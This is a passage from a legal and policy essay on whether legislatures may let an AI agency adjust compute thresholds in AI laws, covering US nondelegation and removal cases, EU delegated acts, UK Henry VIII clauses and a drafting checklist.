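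The name of the model is sensitive too. Someone who reads that Upstart is good at planning work with pathogens can ask Upstart instead of reading the annex. Software security researchers have long faced a similar problem, and many give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. An AI office could likewise withhold the model's name until the developer has added safeguards, and then publish it so that the public can judge how the office and the developer behaved.

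This won't work if people have already downloaded the weights, because the developer can't repair their copies. Publishing the name would then mostly help attackers, perhaps for years. The office might have to keep it secret indefinitely, with the inspector general and a congressional committee checking each year that secrecy was still justified. Meanwhile, the office could lower the threshold for future models, though it would have to explain the change to the affected companies without revealing its best evidence.

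## How much rewriting may a legislature delegate?

Suppose Congress wrote an AI agency's updating power in one sentence: "The Administrator may modify any technical threshold in this Act." The clause resembles Section 6 of the Center for AI Policy's bill but omits that section's purpose of protecting against major security risks. American courts would probably uphold it, but they might read it so narrowly that the agency couldn't make the changes it most needed.

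### An intelligible principle

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress can't pass that power on. But it can let an agency settle details if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts check whether the statute states a general policy and the limits of the agency's power.

Most statutes easily survive challenges under the nondelegation doctrine. A *Harvard Law Review* commentary, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. One statute let the president ban shipments of petroleum products without specifying when or why he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with little guidance beyond the aim of reviving the economy.

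The commentary discusses a case about the contributions that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects from phone companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. In early 2022 the FCC took 25.2% of the companies' projected revenue. The statute sets no maximum and only requires the contributions to be "sufficient", so the challengers argued that Congress had to add a numerical cap.

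The majority in the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025, disagreed. It reasoned that a numerical cap of $5 trillion would restrain nobody, while the word "sufficient" rules out both too little and too much. For example, a friend asked to order enough food for five people hasn't followed the instructions if he orders 500 pizzas.

The statute also describes the subsidised service as "evolving" and tells the FCC to redefine it periodically as technology advances. The challengers argued that this let the agency redefine its programme however it liked. The Court replied that if Congress had specified a landline in every home, the programme would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could change which services it subsidised, but each had to be essential, affordable and already used by most households. This is the best precedent for letting an agency rewrite a law's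 technical details. An AI law could likewise define the danger it is meant to catch and let an agency adjust the compute figure.

The one-line clause has no criteria. A court would look for a purpose elsewhere in the Act and would probably find one, but Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. A narrow technical definition needs little guidance, while rules that affect the whole economy need much more. "Any technical threshold" is broad enough to allow both kinds of change. Raising a threshold from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 operations would affect a few giant companies. Lowering it to 10^20, which one A100 chip can perform in under four days, would cover a huge number of ordinary businesses.

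According to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, lower courts will probably develop this idea of proportion, which Justice Kavanaugh stressed in his concurring opinion. The three dissenting justices wanted stricter limits. State legislatures have to satisfy their own constitutions. California's courts, for example, ask whether the legislature itself settled the fundamental policy.

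*Consumers' Research* also bears on private benchmarks and verifiers. A company owned by an association of phone carriers prepares the FCC's financial projections. The Court found this lawful because the FCC makes the final decision, even if it rarely changes the company's figures. In 1936 the Court had struck down a statute that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry, but in 1940 it upheld one that let coal companies propose prices for an agency to approve, reject or change. A law that automatically adopted each new version of a private benchmark would be harder to defend. A research institute has less to gain from setting the rules than a coal producer, but the agency can easily avoid the problem by approving each version before it takes effect.

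### What "modify" and "threshold" allow

The Supreme Court has interpreted a clause much like this one. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the FCC had the power to "modify any requirement" in a section that made phone companies file their prices. The FCC used this power to make filing optional for every long-distance company except the dominant one. The Court held that to modify something means to change it moderately, and that the FCC had gone too far. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court relied on the same meaning when it held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules didn't let the education secretary cancel about $430 billion of debt.

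The Administrator could therefore probably double or halve a threshold, but would have a weak legal case for dividing it by 100 or replacing training compute with a test score. At the standard rate of threefold efficiency gains a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls 100-fold in a little over four years. An agency might match that fall in several moderate steps, though a court could judge the steps by their combined effect.

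The major questions doctrine adds to the risk. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, and it found none for the EPA's plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. An AI company fighting a much lower threshold would surely cite this case. The agency could answer that Congress created it to regulate frontier models and expressly told it to change the thresholds. That answer should be enough to justify regulating the largest developers, but it is much weaker if the agency uses that power to regulate everyday chatbots.

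Under *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide for themselves what the clause means, although an agency's view may still persuade them if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent. For the previous forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that practice in a dispute over whether herring boats had to pay for the government's monitors.

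Congress can still leave a definition to an agency. In the same opinion, the Court recognised that some statutes "expressly delegate" the power to give a term its meaning. Its example was a welfare law that let a federal secretary set the standards for when a father counted as unemployed. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) report that some readers saw more room for agency discretion in two key paragraphs of *Loper Bright* than in the rest. The Cato Institute also reads the decision as leaving true delegations of policymaking unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that courts will keep reviewing agencies' choices under these delegations by the deferential "arbitrary and capricious" standard. How to recognise a true delegation remains uncertain, since an essay in Notice & Comment finds that the cases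 the Court cited give little guidance.

Under the one-line clause, a judge would therefore decide whether a $1 billion spending test or an 80% benchmark score is a "technical threshold", and would not have to accept the agency's view. If the judge decided that it is, the agency would have considerable freedom in choosing the number. Congress could avoid most of this dispute by writing that "frontier model" has the meaning the Administrator gives it by regulation, within stated limits, and that the Administrator may "set, raise, lower or replace" the measure.

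### A fast power that survived

Violating an AI law can be a crime, as some violations would be under the Center's 2024 bill, so changing a threshold can change what is criminal. Since 1984, American drug law has let officials make such changes quickly. Before then, chemists could slightly alter a banned drug and sell the result until it too was banned, which typically took 6 to 12 months. Congress therefore let the Attorney General ban a drug temporarily on 30 days' notice if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".

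The Drug Enforcement Administration used this power in 1987 against a drug called Euphoria. Its agents then found a working laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, who were convicted of making the drug. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the couple argued before the Supreme Court that Congress must give more than an intelligible principle when it lets officials define crimes. The Court unanimously upheld the convictions. It didn't decide whether crimes need more guidance, because this statute gave enough to meet a stricter standard. The Attorney General had to consider the history and extent of the drug's abuse and the risk to public health, and make the findings required for a permanent ban.

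The Toubys also complained that the same official defined the crime and prosecuted it. The Court answered that the separation of powers concerns the three branches and doesn't dictate how Congress divides work within one of them. Nobody could challenge a temporary ban directly in court, but a defendant could challenge it at trial. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, considered this opportunity essential.

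At the time of *Touby*, a temporary ban lasted a year, plus six months if officials had started the permanent procedure. (Congress has since doubled both periods.) The case therefore supports a temporary threshold of about eighteen months, provided the statute requires a finding of urgent danger and lists what officials must consider. The one-line clause does neither. Also, a drug ban names one substance, while a lower threshold may cover models the agency has never heard of, so the precedent fits an emergency order against a single model better than a temporary threshold for everyone.

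### Keeping Congress in control

Legislators who hesitate to delegate might add "unless either House objects within 90 days" to the clause so that they can stop a change they dislike. The EU's AI Act works much like this, but in the United States those words would be void. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha, a student who overstayed his visa, remain in the country, and the House of Representatives voted to overrule them. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

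The Congressional Review Act of 1996 stays within this limit. Agencies send their new rules to Congress, which can reject a rule by joint resolution under a fast procedure that avoids a Senate filibuster. The president can veto the resolution, and presidents seldom want to reject their own agencies' rules. Congress used the Act to reject only one rule before 2017, then 16 in 2017 and 2018, mostly from the end of the Obama administration. The Act is therefore a weak check on a threshold except after a change of president.

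Rejection can also do lasting damage, because the ban prevents the agency from reissuing much the same rule. If Congress rejected an increase to 3 × 10^26 as premature, companies' critics could cite that vote against a similar increase three years later, when it might be overdue. An AI law could avoid this by letting the agency propose a rejected figure again after a year if it has new evidence.

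Congress can also require its approval before a change takes effect, as Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, but then an update is almost as slow as a new statute. A milder option, which *Chadha* allows, is to require that rules be reported to Congress and take effect only after a waiting period, as Congress did with the supercomputer limits.

### The president controls the Administrator

Congress used to protect some regulators from political pressure by letting the president dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld his power to dismiss her in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, and overruled the 1935 decision that had protected her office. The majority reasoned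 that making binding regulations and enforcing them are executive tasks, so the president must be able to remove the people who do them.

More than two dozen multi-member agencies have similar protections, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes those protections as precarious. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the protections for the Federal Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook* because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

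A president who wanted a threshold of 10^27 could therefore dismiss an Administrator who refused to set it. The Congressional Research Service lists some checks Congress still has. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee, and a statute can impose procedures, a quorum or a supermajority vote. If an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote requirement would mean the president's party needed at least one vote from the other side. But it could produce deadlocks like the Federal Election Commission's split over deepfakes, leaving an outdated threshold in force.

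The Court didn't decide whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency's head from being fired. This matters for anyone whose job is to challenge the Administrator, such as the public-interest deputy in the Center's 2024 bill. For now, it is safer to rely on published reasons and on courts to set aside any change made without them.

### Europe's "essential elements"

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a delegated act may change only "non-essential elements" of a law. The law must also define the aims, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. The one-line clause specifies no aim or duration, so it would violate Article 290 even if the Commission used it only for minor changes.

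A compute threshold is a harder case, but it is probably non-essential as long as it still identifies the models that legislators chose to regulate. In a 2012 judgment about border patrols at sea, the EU's Court of Justice held that a matter is essential if it requires political choices that weigh conflicting interests. A threshold fits that description fairly well, since it determines which companies must bear heavy duties for everyone else's safety. But the AI Act's legislators made the main choice themselves when they decided to regulate models that match the most advanced ones, and the compute figure is only evidence that a model does.

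That condition limits the Commission, as a dispute over vacuum cleaners shows. The legislature wanted energy labels to reflect consumption during use, but the Commission's delegated act based them on tests with an empty dust container. The manufacturer Dyson sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the act because the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the law. If the Commission lowered the AI threshold to 10^23 to catch dangerous models trained with less compute, a developer could similarly argue that its model is nowhere near the most advanced. Only the legislature clearly has the power to change the law's aim from covering the most capable models to covering models above a fixed level of danger.

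In the United Kingdom the dispute is more political than legal, because Parliament can delegate almost anything. Critics call a power to amend statutes by regulation a "Henry VIII clause", after the king who ruled partly by proclamation. In its 2021 report *Democracy Denied?*, a House of Lords committee complained that governments used such powers too freely. Parliament can usually accept or reject these regulations but not amend them, and the House of Commons hasn't rejected one since 1979. Ministers reply that Parliament has no time to debate every technical change. The Online Safety Act already lets ministers, after advice from Ofcom, set how many users a website needs to fall into the most heavily regulated category.

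### Should officials decide whom a law covers?

A delegation can be lawful and still be wrong. An official who can move the threshold in an AI law decides who has to obey the law. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^23 operations would extend the same duties from a handful of very large models to hundreds of models. Legislators who voted for the law with the higher threshold might have rejected it with the lower one. People who disagree with the change can't vote out an Administrator who made it, as they could a legislator.

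Companies also need to know the law before they act. A start-up may spend a year planning a training run and design it to stay at half the threshold. If the agency then lowers the threshold below that level while the model is training, the start-up has to stop, pay for duties it never budgeted for, or break the law. Even if the agency never does this, investors may avoid the start-up because the agency could.

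Neil Chilson attacked the 2024 model bill partly on democratic grounds. In early 2026, the White House advised Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. It preferred existing agencies, which know their own industries, and standards led by companies. This is more an objection to a new agency than to adjustable thresholds, since Congress could let an existing department change them.

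The best argument for letting officials adjust a threshold is that a fixed number doesn't keep the law's coverage fixed. If Congress leaves a threshold at 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that the law will cover more than eleven times as many models at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2025, even though no one voted for that increase. More efficient training will also allow some dangerous models to fall below the threshold. Elected legislators can decide which dangers justify regulation and how much of a burden is acceptable, then let officials set the threshold that carries out those decisions.

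Presidential control weakens an agency's independence but makes it more accountable, because voters can blame the president for a bad threshold. That accountability is limited, since few people will choose a president because of a threshold. Legal certainty is easier to provide. A company learns more from a rule with a published figure and six months' notice than from a statute that requires "reasonable care", even if the figure changes every two years. The law can also exempt training runs that began before a change, except in emergencies.

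The democratic objection is convincing against the one-line clause, which would let an official regulate almost anyone who trains a model, but much less so against a power with a clear purpose and limits.

### A drafting checklist

| Item | Possible wording | Limit or objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Thresholds must cover models that materially increase the risk of mass casualties, and no more models than necessary | Intelligible principle; the EU's requirement to define the aim |
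| Listed factors | The agency must consider measured abilities, efficiency gains, incidents and compliance costs, and give its reasons | Intelligible principle, especially for crimes; political pressure after *Slaughter* |
| Express power to define | The agency may "set, raise, lower or replace" the measure | *Loper Bright*; the narrow meaning of "modify"; major questions |
| Upper and lower bounds | No more than a tenfold change in either direction in two years | Major questions; the democratic objection |
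| Notice period | 180 days normally; 30 days for an emergency threshold that expires after 18 months | Legal certainty; the conditions in *Touby* |
| Legislative review | Each change goes to Congress before it takes effect, with a fast vote on a joint resolution to reject it | *Chadha*; the democratic objection |
| Approval of private tests | A new benchmark version counts only after the agency adopts it | The ban on delegating power to private bodies |

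The bounds are the hardest item to get right. After *Consumers' Research*, Congress doesn't need numerical limits to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but such limits reassure legislators who fear overreach. Fixed bounds also go out of date. If a law started with a threshold of 10^26 operations and never let the agency go below 10^25, an agency keeping pace with threefold yearly efficiency gains would reach the lower bound in 25 months.

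Limiting the speed of change works better. A limit of tenfold every two years would let the agency keep pace with threefold yearly gains, which compound to ninefold over that period, but not with sixfold yearly gains, which compound to 36-fold. If the agency needed a larger change, it could send Congress a proposal for a fast vote and use its emergency power until Congress decided.
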